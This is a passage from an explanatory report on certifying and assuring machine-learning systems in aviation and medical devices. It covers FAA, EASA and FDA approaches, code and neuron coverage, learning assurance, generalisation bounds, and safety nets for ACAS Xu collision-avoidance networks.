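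For the three-neuron alert, the risk is easy to bound. With the first set of parameters, the score can't change by more than 1 for each 100 feet of altitude. But in a network with many layers, each layer can magnify the differences it receives. If each of ten layers could double a difference (an invented figure), a change of 0.001 in the input could become a change of about 1 in the output. Most changes would have a much smaller effect, but engineers would need to find the exceptions. For small networks, they can sometimes prove that none exist.

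This problem is unrelated to repeatability. A detector that misses the man in the shadow will miss him every time an engineer replays the image. The altitude alert trained without examples of low flight was also deterministic, and it stayed silent every time the aircraft was below the selected altitude.

Engineers can therefore restore most of the properties in the table if they accept the tradeoffs. They can make answers repeatable, fix the hardware, limit the running time and control the training. But when people object that neural networks are "non-deterministic", they often mean that nobody can predict what a network will do with an untried input. This is a serious objection, and repeatable arithmetic doesn't answer it. Engineers need evidence of how the network responds to small changes and to situations missing from its training data.

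Repeatability is still important because it lets investigators replay a failure. Cankaya wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor and reproduces, bit for bit, the calculations a language model performs on several types of GPU. He wrote it to help inspectors verify international agreements on AI development, but accident investigators could use the same idea. Most of the conditions they would need to know are fixed in advance. The main exception is the batch size, which an operator could record as a single number for each step.

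### Learned and learning systems

Even a perfectly repeatable network can give different results after someone retrains it. The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* therefore distinguishes learned AI, which is a frozen model, from learning AI, which continues to change while it is in use.

Assurance for learned AI can happen during design, as it does for other software. The developer may use flight data to train a better version, but each new version has to go through assurance again. Learning AI keeps changing during operation, so nobody can check each version this way, and the safety argument has to cover the learning process. The FAA treats this as a research topic and thinks learning AI may need new regulations, for example to require active monitoring or repeated certification. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will at first accept only networks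 that learn from labelled examples and finish learning before they enter service.

The argument for freezing a network is that the one in the aircraft stays the same as the one the engineers tested, so their evidence still applies. A network that keeps learning might learn to respond badly from a run of unusual flights, and the engineers' evidence would not cover the changed network.

Freezing a model has drawbacks, however. The FAA points out that the need to assure each update limits how often a developer can release one, even though data from service may reveal faults that need correcting quickly. A frozen model can also become less accurate if its operating conditions change. The FAA therefore expects developers to consider the conditions a system will meet over its whole life, and to monitor it in service. Changing conditions are a minor concern for an altitude alert, because a height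 of 200 feet stays the same, but a much greater one in hospitals, where patients, treatments and equipment change all the time.

### When a frozen medical model goes out of date

In a 2019 discussion paper, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, defined a locked algorithm as one that gives the same result each time it receives the same input and does not change with use. It defined an adaptive algorithm as one that changes its behaviour through a learning process. The definition of "locked" combines two properties that don't always occur together. For example, a language model on a busy server doesn't change with use, but it may still give different answers to the same question.

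Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017) studied how locked models perform over time in *Calibration Drift in Regression and Machine Learning Models for Acute Kidney Injury*. They built seven models to predict which patients would suffer sudden kidney damage in hospital, using records of patients admitted to US veterans' hospitals in 2003. They then tested the models, unchanged, on patients from the next nine years.

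All seven models remained good at ranking patients from low to high risk, but they increasingly overestimated the risk itself. This overestimation was worse in the conventional statistical models than in the neural network and the random forest, another machine-learning method. It was closely linked to changes in how often the kidney damage occurred. A model that doctors can read and understand may therefore go out of date as quickly as a neural network, or faster.

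Suppose a model predicts a 10% risk of a condition for each of 1,000 patients, and about 100 of them develop it. Some years later, better care has halved the rate. A similar group would now have about 50 cases, but the frozen model still predicts a 10% risk for each patient. If the hospital raises an alarm at 10%, its staff will respond to twice as many alarms for each real case and may start to ignore the alarms. The model can still rank higher-risk patients above lower-risk ones, so a developer who checked only the ranking would miss the problem.

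The study shows that a frozen model's predictions can become less accurate even though its calculations stay the same. It doesn't show how fast approved devices lose accuracy, because it looked at one condition in one hospital system and used models built for research.

Letting the model update itself could make it worse. Suppose a program warns doctors about patients who are likely to develop a serious infection, and the doctors treat them in time. The hospital's records will then show many patients who had the warning signs but never became seriously ill. A model that retrains itself on these records could learn to treat the signs as harmless and stop giving the warnings that had kept the patients well. Someone needs to check for this before a new version reaches patients.

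### Approving changes in advance

A manufacturer that changes a medical device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness normally has to apply to the FDA again. For a model that needs retraining every year, this means an application every year. The FDA now offers an alternative called a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make and how it will check them, and the FDA reviews this plan together with the original device. The manufacturer can then make those changes without applying again. The US Congress wrote these plans into law in 2022.

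One of the first devices with such a plan was Caption Guidance, which the FDA authorised in February 2020. It uses AI to tell medical staff how to move the probe when taking ultrasound images of the heart. The FDA's detailed recommendations came later, in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). The following invented example shows how a manufacturer might follow them for a device like Caption Guidance.

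1. **Describe the change.** The manufacturer will retrain the model so that it helps users get clear images from patients with obesity more often. It will release one update a year, and every hospital will get the same version.
2. **Plan the data.** It will collect new scans from several hospitals and set some aside for testing. The people who train the model will have no access to the test scans, which will mostly come from other hospitals.
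3. **Plan the retraining.** It will start once it has 5,000 new scans, or sooner if the device's accuracy falls. The plan states which parts of the model may change.
4. **Set the tests.** The new version must give a clear image in at least 90% of test patients, and must not do noticeably worse for any group of patients. The manufacturer will compare it with both the original version and the latest one. If it fails, the manufacturer will record the failure and not release the update.
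5. **Plan the release.** The manufacturer will tell users what has changed, update the instructions, and watch for problems afterwards.
6. **Assess the impact.** It will weigh the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together. For example, training on more patients with obesity might make the device worse for very thin patients.

The comparison with the original version in the fourth step is particularly useful because it can reveal small losses that add up over several updates. If each of ten updates made the device half a percentage point less accurate, each might look acceptable compared with the previous version, but together they would reduce its accuracy by five percentage points.

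The FDA also recommends a table that links each planned change to the methods for making and checking it. This resembles traceability in conventional software, which instead links requirements to lines of code.

The FDA recommends that a plan cover only a limited number of specific changes, and the device must keep its intended use. For instance, a program authorised to guide heart scans couldn't become one that diagnoses heart disease. If a manufacturer departs from its plan, the device will generally count as "adulterated and misbranded" under US law, and the FDA can have it seized.

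Devices that update themselves automatically are still a difficult case. The FDA will consider plans for them, but acknowledges that they are more complex and suggests that manufacturers set clear limits on what an automatic update can change. If a device adapts separately to each hospital, hospitals could also end up with different versions, and the manufacturer has to explain which local conditions justify a local change.

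The FAA wants assurance for each new version of a learned system, while the FDA is willing to approve a procedure for producing new versions. The FDA's approach clearly adapts the principles, and it makes sense where a model is likely to go out of date. But it depends heavily on the planned tests. If the test scans include no patients with a rare heart defect, the manufacturer could follow its plan perfectly and still release an update that fails for those patients. Approving each version separately wouldn't necessarily solve this, because a regulator who saw only the same test results would miss the fault too. But it would give someone outside the company another chance to notice that the tests left those patients out.

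### The current rules for medical devices

The FDA said in January 2025 that it had authorised more than 1,000 devices that use AI. Nearly all of them reached the market before the agency issued its first final guidance on change control plans for such devices in December 2024. The current version, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), dates from August 2025 and keeps the same three main parts: the planned changes, the methods for making and checking them, and the assessment of their impact. The guidance is not legally binding, so manufacturers can propose another approach that meets the law. The FDA's draft *Predetermined Change Control Plans for Medical Devices* (2024) proposes extending the idea beyond AI.

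IEC 62304, the standard for medical-device software, has long required manufacturers to analyse the effects of each change, repeat the affected development work, and check the result. A retrained model fits this process only partly. In ordinary software, an engineer can often show that a change to one part does not affect the others, and so test only what the change affects. Retraining may alter every parameter in a network, so the manufacturer has little reason to assume that any of its old test results still hold.

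In the European Union, independent organisations called notified bodies assess most higher-risk medical devices, and a manufacturer needs their approval for changes that could affect a device's safety or performance. For high-risk AI systems that continue to learn after they reach the market, the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has a provision similar to the American plan. If the provider described a change in the documents for the original assessment, the change does not count as a "substantial modification" and so does not trigger a new assessment under the Act.

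## Traceable requirements and code coverage when behaviour comes from data

DO-178C depends on engineers being able to trace every line of code to a requirement. They can do this for ordinary software but not for the individual parameters of a neural network, and retraining can change every one of those parameters.

### From requirement to code and back

Developers link each high-level requirement to the low-level requirements that refine it, each low-level requirement to the code that implements it, and the requirements at both levels to their tests. For the altitude alert, the record might look like this, with the leftover landing-gear branch in the last row.

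| High-level requirement | Low-level requirement | Code | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert the crew at a deviation of 200 feet or more | Subtract the selected altitude from the displayed altitude | `deviation = displayed_altitude - selected_altitude` | 199 and 200 feet, above and below |
| Alert the crew at a deviation of 200 feet or more | Drop the sign and compare with 200 | `alert = abs(deviation) >= 200` | 199 and 200 feet, above and below |
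| None | None | `if gear_down: alert = False` | None |

Engineers can trace requirements to code and tests to find any that nobody built or checked, and trace code back to requirements to find code that no requirement calls for, such as the landing-gear branch.

Some code legitimately doesn't trace to any high-level requirement. For example, a programmer might decide that the alert must stay on for at least half a second so that it doesn't flicker. Engineers call this a derived requirement, and they have to pass it to the people doing the safety assessment, because a choice that looks like a detail to a programmer can create a hazard.

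However, people write these links, and the colleague who left the branch in the code could also have omitted it from the table. Structural coverage doesn't depend on anyone's record, and engineers have to explain any code that the tests never ran. A test case or requirement may be missing, the code may not belong there, or the developers may have deliberately switched it off for this product.

The coverage tool must check for more at higher software levels. At Level C, the tests must run every statement. At Level B, they must also make every decision come out both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC).

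### Modified condition/decision coverage

MC/DC matters for decisions that combine several conditions. The tests must show that each condition can change the outcome while the others stay the same. Suppose the altitude alert should sound if the deviation is at least 200 feet (A) and the crew have selected an altitude (B), or if the crew are pressing a test button (C).

```
alert = (A and B) or C
```

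Three conditions have eight combinations, but four tests are enough.

| Test | A | B | C | Alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | false | sounds |
| 2 | false | true | false | silent |
| 3 | true | false | false | silent |
| 4 | true | false | true | sounds |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A, and the outcome changes, so A affects the outcome by itself. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for B, and tests 3 and 4 for C. A decision with *n* separate conditions needs at least *n* + 1 tests, so ten conditions may need only 11 tests instead of the 1,024 needed to try every combination.

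These few tests catch some likely mistakes. Suppose the programmer typed "or" instead of "and", so that the code reads (A or B) or C. A Level B developer could satisfy the coverage rule with two tests, one with A and B both true and one with everything false, and the faulty code would pass both. But the faulty code fails tests 2 and 3 in the table, because the alert sounds when it should stay silent.

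MC/DC would also expose the landing-gear branch if someone had written it into the decision as a fourth condition. No requirement mentions the landing gear, so every test would leave the gear up, and the tool would report that this condition never changed the decision's outcome.

### Full coverage of a faulty network

The three-neuron network that trained without examples of low flight has this code, where *d* is again the deviation in hundreds of feet:

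```
h1 = max(0, 1*d + 0)
h2 = max(0, -1*d + 0)
alert = 1*h1 + 0*h2 - 2 >= 0
```

The program has no branches, so any input runs all three lines. One test with the aircraft 300 feet too high gives a score of 1, the alert sounds as it should, and statement coverage is 100%.

A stricter tool could treat each `max` as a decision, since each one either passes its input on or replaces it with zero. Two tests then complete MC/DC. With the aircraft 300 feet too high, h1 is on, h2 is off and the alert sounds. With the aircraft 100 feet too low, h1 is off, h2 is on and the alert stays silent. Both results are correct, and the network has met the coverage rule for Level A, but the alert would stay silent however far the aircraft sank below its altitude.

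The requirement calls for a test at 200 feet below, which would reveal the fault. Coverage is supposed to catch tests that people forget to write, but it would not catch this omission, because the network's fault is a zero that should have been a one in a line that every test runs. A stray function in a hand-written program has its own code, so coverage shows whether the tests reach it.

Larger networks have the same problem. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree, so a single test case can reach 100% coverage. Cofer calls the traceability objectives irrelevant because neither the weights nor the lines of code represent design choices traceable to a particular requirement.

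The aviation industry put this on record in April 2021, in SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), known in the field as the statement of concerns. A joint committee of SAE and its European counterpart EUROCAE had reviewed the existing standards for compatibility with machine learning. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, describes the main gap. People design conventional software for people to read and audit, whereas a machine produces the low-level design of a network, and nobody can trace that design directly to what the aircraft needs. Bezzecchi and colleagues list further concerns from the 2021 document, including gaps in training data and the uncertainty that a network's outputs bring into the conventional systems around it. After publishing the 2021 document, the committee began work on a new standard.

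### Counting neurons instead of lines

Researchers tried to keep coverage useful by changing what the tests have to reach. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to DeepXplore, a 2017 tool whose developers proposed neuron coverage, the share of neurons that at least one test pushes above a chosen threshold. Later researchers divided each neuron's range into sections and counted how many the tests reached. Others proposed surprise coverage, which compares the network's internal response to each test with its responses to the training data, and is higher when the tests range from familiar to strange.

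Another tool, DeepCover, adapts MC/DC itself. It treats each neuron as a decision and the neurons in the previous layer as its conditions. Under one of its criteria, two tests cover a pair of neurons in adjacent layers if the earlier neuron switches on or off between the tests, the others in its layer do not, and the later neuron also switches.

On the faulty altitude network, this works better than ordinary MC/DC. When the deviation changes from zero to 300 feet above, h1 switches on, h2 stays off and the alert activates, so that pair is covered. When the deviation changes from zero to 300 feet below, h2 switches on but the score stays at −2. No other test can cover the pair of h2 and the alert, because the network multiplies h2 by zero. The engineers would learn that h2 can't affect the alert by itself, and would have good reason to ask why.

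Coverage testing would miss a slightly different fault. If training had produced 0.1 instead of the zero, h2 could set off the alert, but only at 2,000 feet or more below the selected altitude. A test at 2,500 feet below would complete the coverage and pass. In a network with thousands of neurons, engineers would also struggle to interpret a pair that their tests failed to cover, because few neurons have a function that anyone could state.

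Early experiments with coverage were also discouraging. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) reports that DeepCover's developers found that 25 random inputs brought neuron coverage close to 100%. It also reports odd behaviour in corner cases that lay beyond full coverage. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) compared seven coverage measures on six pairings of model and dataset, with five sizes of test set, for a total of 210 combinations. It concluded that coverage was not a good indicator of how well a test set finds faults.

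Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, repeated an earlier comparison between two ways of generating tests. One searches for inputs that raise coverage, and the other uses the network's gradients to find inputs that fool it. They confirmed that the coverage-driven approach was less effective, but it seemed to find a different kind of defect, since retraining a network on the gradient-based examples did not repair the defects that the coverage-driven tests had found.

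Newer work has led to much the same conclusion. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) counts 19 empirical studies between 2019 and 2025. In such studies, a bigger test set usually raises coverage and also finds more errors, so the two can appear related even when neither predicts the other. In a 2024 experiment that Guo and colleagues describe, researchers therefore kept the size fixed and varied the share of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make the network fail. Surprise coverage rose with the number of errors, but the measures based on neuron outputs did not. When the researchers varied how many kinds of object the test images showed, neuron coverage changed but surprise coverage barely did. An engineer who wanted a test set that was both varied and good at finding errors couldn't rely on either measure.

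Other studies in the survey found only a weak link between coverage and a network's resistance to small disturbances, and no strong link with fairness. In a 2025 study, researchers altered inputs in ways that should leave the answer unchanged, and counted how often it changed anyway. Some coverage measures were correlated with this count, but the correlation did not hold across datasets, alterations and test-set sizes.

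Kim and colleagues tested a more sophisticated measure called Neural Coverage, which Yuan and colleagues had proposed in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (2021). It measures how widely the outputs of each layer vary and how they vary together. But adding tests can lower the score. For example, if two tests give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, though the four tests together are at least as thorough as the original pair.

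Yuan and colleagues dealt with this by ignoring any test that failed to raise the score, which makes the score depend on the order of the tests. Kim and colleagues shuffled the same images 20 times for each of several networks, and the score varied by up to 10.42%. They also found that the last layer supplied more than 89% of the total. The score also has no maximum, so a developer can't tell when to stop testing.

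Finally, Kim and colleagues compared two test sets on 101 networks with artificial faults. The ordinary test images exposed 44 of them. A set of images altered slightly, without changing the network's answers, exposed 46, although Yuan and colleagues had ranked it as weaker. The difference is small, but it contradicts that ranking, which Yuan and colleagues had used to show that their measure worked. Kim and colleagues add that the field has no comprehensive collection of real faults in networks. Without one, nobody can say how many of the mistakes developers actually make would show up under any of these measures.

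### Learning assurance and the W-shaped process

EASA instead moved most of the checking to the data and the training. Its *Concept Paper*, whose second issue appeared in 2024, calls this learning assurance. The term covers all the planned work needed to give engineers adequate confidence that they have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The trained model must meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, handle inputs that were not in its training data, and remain robust in difficult conditions. EASA keeps the conventional, requirements-based approach for the system as a whole and changes it only where learning replaces design.

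Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V. Requirements and design run down the left side, the code is at the bottom, and testing runs up the right side, with each test facing the requirement it checks. In a joint project that ended in 2020, EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company that makes autonomous flight software, added a second V to make a W. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, describe the steps, which for a learned altitude alert would go roughly like this:

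1. **Requirements.** Engineers state what the network must do and in what conditions, using conventional methods.
2. **Data management.** They collect and label examples of deviations, and divide them into sets for training, validation and testing.
3. **Planning the learning.** They choose the possible architectures, the measures of success, and the hardware and software for training.
4. **Training.** They train several candidates, compare them on the validation set, and keep the best one.
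5. **Verifying the trained model.** They run it on the test set, which has played no part in training, and study where it fails.
6. **Implementation.** They convert the frozen model into a form that the aircraft's computer can run.
7. **Verifying the implemented model.** They check that the conversion hasn't changed its behaviour, and measure running time and memory use.
8. **Independent check of data and learning.** They confirm that they used the data correctly and that it matches the requirements.
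9. **Verifying the requirements.** They test the whole system by conventional methods.

The fifth step is the middle peak of the W. By then, engineers have a network that works on a workstation, but they have built nothing for the aircraft.

Engineers who find a problem at this peak go back to the data or the training, and EASA warns that this can spoil the test set. If a team tries 50 networks on the same test images until one passes, that network may be no better than the rest and may just happen to suit those images. The team would need a new test set to find out.

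The joint committee's draft standard, ED-324/ARP6983, uses the same W and the same idea of learning assurance. It was still under development in mid-2026, according to EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The draft adds a layer of engineering between the aircraft system and the individual software and hardware items. In this layer, engineers assure each machine-learning constituent as a single unit, which consists of one or more models and the data processing they need to run.

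This grouping makes sense because a network's behaviour depends on how its input is processed beforehand. If a camera program crops images differently from the program that prepared the training data, the network can fail even though none of its weights are wrong. The committee allows a constituent to contain several pieces of software and hardware or to be part of a single piece.

Under the draft, developers set requirements for the constituent, manage the data, design and train the model, and verify the results. They then follow the existing standards, such as DO-178C for software, which the draft leaves unchanged. Code coverage is still useful here because the code that multiplies and adds is conventional. But Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that engineers can't confirm that the installed model is faithful to the trained one by checking individual pieces. They have to assess this after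 putting the pieces together.

EASA has started to turn its guidance into rules. It published a first proposal in November 2025. A second, due in 2026, is meant to apply the framework to particular areas of aviation (*EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation*, 2025).

### Requirements on the data

Data partly replaces low-level requirements in this process, so EASA wants applicants to write requirements for the data too. These must cover its accuracy, resolution, format, labelling and protection against corruption. Applicants must be able to say where each item came from and what they did to it afterwards. For safety-related uses, the test set can't share any data points with the training or validation sets.

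The data must also be complete, meaning it includes every kind of situation in the operational design domain, and representative, meaning it includes them in the right proportions. A set of runway photographs with a thousand sunny days and one foggy morning might be complete, but it would not be representative of an airport where fog is common.

One method EASA suggests for checking completeness is to divide the domain into cells and count the examples in each. For the altitude alert, engineers could divide the range from 2,000 feet below the selected altitude to 2,000 feet above it into 40 bands of 100 feet. In the training data that contained no low flight, all 20 bands below the selected altitude would be empty. This count would reveal the fault that full MC/DC missed, before anyone had trained a network.

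The count becomes harder as the number of conditions grows. A runway detector might depend on ten conditions, such as distance, angle, rain and the height of the sun. If engineers divide each into ten bands, there are 10 billion cells, and most will stay empty however much data they collect. For the final check on testing, EASA therefore asks applicants to cover all pairs of conditions. Ten conditions make 45 pairs, and each pair has 100 combinations, so there are only 4,500 to cover. But a detector that fails only when the sun is low, the runway is wet and the paint is worn could pass a test of every pair.

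Some conditions don't divide into bands. EASA acknowledges, for example, that nobody can codify every possible background in an image. Drawing on the MLEAP research project, it concludes that engineers have to assess completeness case by case, using several methods and a good deal of expert judgement. Airbus Protect and two partners carried out the project to find concrete ways of meeting the objectives, and EASA has since published the final report.

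Testing has to look for three sources of unintended behaviour, which Cofer calls generalisation, stability and robustness. Generalisation concerns inputs inside the domain that fall between training examples, such as a deviation of 237 feet when the data contained only 230 and 240. Stability concerns small disturbances around a training example, and robustness concerns inputs near the edge of the domain. EASA adds inputs designed to make the system fail and inputs from outside the domain.

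In the final step, which EASA calls "verification of verification", applicants confirm that they have tested every requirement, that the test data covers the whole domain, and that they have checked stability throughout it. EASA says this supports confidence that the model has no unintended behaviour, which was the purpose of structural coverage.

### Why generalisation bounds are too loose

EASA also asks applicants to provide "quantifiable generalisation bounds". A network usually makes more errors on new inputs than on the examples it trained on, and the difference is the generalisation gap. A bound is a guarantee that this gap is smaller than some figure, with a stated probability. EASA gives a classic example:

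```
gap < sqrt( (V * ln(2N / V) + ln(1 / p)) / N )
```

*N* is the number of training examples and *p* is the chance that the guarantee fails. *V* is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which measures how many examples a type of model could fit perfectly however they were labelled. Fitting the training data is weak evidence if the model could have fitted any labels, so a larger *V* gives a weaker guarantee.

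Suppose a simple model has a *V* of 10, and engineers train it on 100,000 examples. If they accept a 1 in 1,000 chance that the guarantee fails, the formula gives a gap of at most about 3 percentage points. If the model gets 1% of its training examples wrong, it should get no more than about 4% of new ones wrong.

For a large network, *V* is typically at least roughly equal to the number of weights. With a *V* of 1 million and 1 million examples, the formula gives a gap of up to 83 percentage points, which is useless. The engineers would need about 10 billion examples to get back to 3 points. EASA admits that bounds for large networks are usually too loose to help unless developers have an "unreasonable amount of training data". It hopes researchers will find tighter ones.

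In the meantime, EASA lets applicants use bounds that are based on test results and don't depend on the model's complexity. With 10,000 independent test examples, engineers can be 99.9% confident that the measured error rate is within about 2 percentage points of the true one. This approach requires a large test set in addition to the training set.

Both kinds of bound assume that future inputs will come from the same mixture of situations as the data. Engineers could calculate a valid bound for the altitude network trained without data from low flight, but it would apply only to aircraft that never sink below their selected altitude. The bounds also limit only the average error. A pedestrian detector that fails on one image in 1,000 may have scattered, harmless failures, or it may fail whenever an image shows someone in a wheelchair.

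Applicants therefore can't usefully meet the regulator's objective for large networks by the intended route, and the fallback amounts to careful testing. Such testing is reasonable for functions that can tolerate a few errors, but it can't provide the additional confidence that MC/DC and traceability helped provide for critical software.

### The FAA's requirements on the finished model

The FAA's *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning likewise says that assurance for such systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance". But the agency is less interested than EASA in how developers produced a network. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that, in meetings with industry, the FAA has described six characteristics of a trained model. It expects applicants to write requirements for each one and then show that the deployed system meets them.

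The right-hand column of this table gives invented requirements for the learned altitude alert.

| Characteristic | What it measures | A possible requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely the output agrees with the expected output in the data | The alert matches its label in every example more than 50 feet from the limit |
| Behaviour | What the model does inside its operational design domain, and what it does outside | The alert works from 29,000 to 41,000 feet, and shows a fault light elsewhere |
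| Expected error | The error when the model makes predictions, as a statistic | On new data, the alert sounds within 10 feet of the limit on average |
| Level of confidence | How good the model's calculation is, in statistical terms | Engineers have 99.9% confidence in the figure for expected error |
| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when the input changes slightly | One foot of deviation changes the score by no more than 0.02 |
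| Data completeness | Whether the data covers all valid inputs | The data includes every 100-foot band from 2,000 feet below to 2,000 feet above |

The FAA uses "unintended behaviour" more narrowly than usual, to mean the model's output for inputs outside the operational design domain. An alert that stays silent at 300 feet below is inside the domain, so under this definition its silence is a failure of precision or of data completeness. Engineers would still catch it if they had the right data, but they should be careful when comparing FAA and European claims about unintended behaviour.

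The FAA's objection to ED-324/ARP6983 follows from this approach. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the agency is concerned that the draft emphasises development processes over evaluation of the model installed in the aircraft. The objection has some force, because a regulator who accepts a good process as evidence of a good product needs some reason to think that one leads to the other. DO-178C's long service record provides such a reason, but learning assurance has almost no service record. A team could also complete every step of the W, keep excellent records, and still produce a network that fails in low sun because nobody considered that condition.

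The committee doesn't accept the description. It told the FAA in August 2025 that its approach is based on performance, and that developers have to set system-level requirements for performance and data quality. It regards a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. It also says that safety in machine learning means the same as performance at set thresholds, which seems too strong, because a network can meet a threshold for average performance and still make all its errors in one dangerous situation.

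The two approaches overlap a good deal in practice. EASA's process includes tests of accuracy, stability and robustness on the final model, and the FAA's list includes data completeness, which nobody can judge from the model alone. They differ mainly over which evidence should decide when records are good and measurements are doubtful, or the other way round. Measurements are the better guide in those cases because they concern the model that will fly. But they have all the limits of testing, and an assessor needs to know how the developers chose the test data before trusting the results.

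### What tracing to the data proves

EASA asks applicants to trace each dataset unambiguously back to its sources and to show that they can reproduce every operation on the data. This gives engineers some protection. If they discover that one camera had a faulty lens, they can find and remove every image it took, then retrain the network. An investigator can check the records to see whether a network ever trained on night landings. And if engineers have linked each requirement to the examples that represent it, a requirement with no examples shows that they forgot something, just as a requirement with no code does in conventional software.

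The trace from behaviour back to a reason for it is much weaker, because each training example may have changed every weight. Suppose all the snowy images used to train a runway detector came from two mountain airports. Every image has a known source and a correct label, and the cell for snow is full. But the network may have learned to find snowy runways by the mountains behind them, and it could fail at a snowy airport on flat land. Checking every pair of conditions would reveal the gap, but only if someone had listed terrain as a condition.

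The records also cannot be used to tell a good network from a bad one with the same history. Engineers could train two networks on identical data from different random starting weights. Both would have the same trace from requirement to data, but they might behave differently between the training examples, and only one might be safe. The trace would be equally likely whether the network was safe or unsafe, so by Kemeny and Oppenheim's measure it would have zero weight as evidence about behaviour. EASA deals with this partly by asking for a separate analysis of how much the result depends on factors such as random starting weights, and by testing the network itself.

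Tracing to data can therefore replace conventional traceability for finding forgotten functions, as long as engineers can list the relevant conditions, but not for finding unwanted ones. Structural coverage could find those because engineers could compare the requirements with the code, which was a separate record of what the software did. In the adapted process, they compare the data with a list of conditions, and the same people usually wrote the list and chose the data to match it. If they never thought of worn paint, it will be missing from both. To check a network's behaviour independently, engineers have to examine what it does across its whole range of inputs, including those they had no reason to suspect.

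## Checking every input: what small networks allow

Engineers can examine a network across its whole range if it has few enough inputs. The best-studied example is ACAS X, a family of systems that warn of a coming collision between aircraft and advise how to avoid it. ACAS Xa, for airliners, advises pilots to climb or descend, and ACAS Xu, for drones, can also advise a turn. ACAS X is the strongest case for constraining a learned system, because the inputs are a handful of numbers and the designers had calculated the best advice for each combination before anyone trained a network.

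### Why the tables outgrew avionics memory

The designers described an encounter as a Markov decision process, a model in which each action changes the odds of what happens next. They divided possible encounters into a grid of states. A computer on the ground then scored each advisory in each state, balancing the risk of collision against needless alerts. The aircraft only has to look up its current state in the resulting table and issue the advisory with the best score.

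*Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) describes the horizontal table for ACAS Xu. The table has seven inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, its bearing, its relative heading, the speed of each aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The five advisories are "clear of conflict" and weak or strong turns to the left or right.

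Each extra input multiplies the size of the table. The first version took hundreds of gigabytes. The designers shrank it by a factor of 180, mostly by removing states where the scores varied smoothly, but that left 120 million states with five scores each, or more than 2 GB. Julian and colleagues thought something under 120 MB would suit older flight computers. Newer computers could hold the whole table, but certifying new hardware is slow and expensive.

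Julian and colleagues trained a network that can replace the table by calculating the five scores from the seven inputs. The aircraft then needs to store only the network's roughly 600,000 parameters, which take up 2.4 MB.

The best two advisories often have similar scores, so a small error can swap them. With ordinary training, the network reproduced the table's turning advisories only 72–74% of the time. Julian and colleagues added a heavier penalty for errors that lowered the best advisory's score or raised another's, and the figure rose to 90–94%. The network was also 50 times slower than the table, so they split it into 45 small networks, each covering one combination of previous advisory and time until loss of separation.

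In 10 million simulated encounters, the final set of networks led to slightly fewer near-collisions than the table, though the networks reversed their advice a little more often. Julian and colleagues attribute the improvement to the networks' scores changing smoothly between grid points, whereas the table uses the nearest point. A network can therefore disagree with the table without being wrong about the encounter.

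Still, an average can hide a lot of disagreement in dangerous situations. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) compares the tables with five networks from the set that researchers use most. The networks agreed with the table in 92–99% of states where its advice was "clear of conflict", but in only 57–70% of states where its advice was to turn. Most states need no turn, so a network can score well overall while often giving the wrong advice when a turn is needed.

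### Building a safety net

A safety net removes these disagreements by storing a correction for each one. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, built safety nets for two open-source prototypes, one based on the horizontal system and one on the vertical. For the horizontal prototype, the steps are:

1. List every input. The grid has 32 distances, 41 bearings and 41 relative headings, which make 53,792 points. There is a separate network for each combination of eight times to closest approach and five previous advisories, so there are 40 networks and 2,151,680 points in all.
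2. Train each network on all of its points. There is no separate test set, because the network will never meet an unfamiliar input and only has to memorise.
3. Run the network on every point and compare its advisory with the original table's.
4. Store each point where the network was wrong, together with the correct advisory, in a small table.
5. In flight, round the measurements to the nearest grid point and look in the small table first. If the point is there, issue the stored advisory. If not, run the network.

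The combined system agrees with the original table at every grid point, however bad the network is. A worse network only needs more corrections. Christensen and colleagues tried networks of different depths, widths and types to find the smallest combined system.

| | Horizontal | Vertical |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points for each network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Correct without the small table | 99.65% | 97.77% |
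| Corrections needed (approximate) | 7,500 | 814,000 |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the small table | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

Both totals fit in a flight computer with 512 MB of memory. On a workstation processor, the horizontal system took about 20 microseconds to produce an output and the vertical one about 46. ACAS X needs only one output a second.

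The main attraction for certification is that the original table serves as a complete specification. Gabreau, Gauffriau and colleagues had already set out an assurance argument for a hybrid of this kind in *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* (2022). Christensen and colleagues add that the hybrid's error on the grid is exactly zero, so it satisfies EASA's objective on generalisation bounds, which large networks can't usefully meet.

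### Whether the network saves anything

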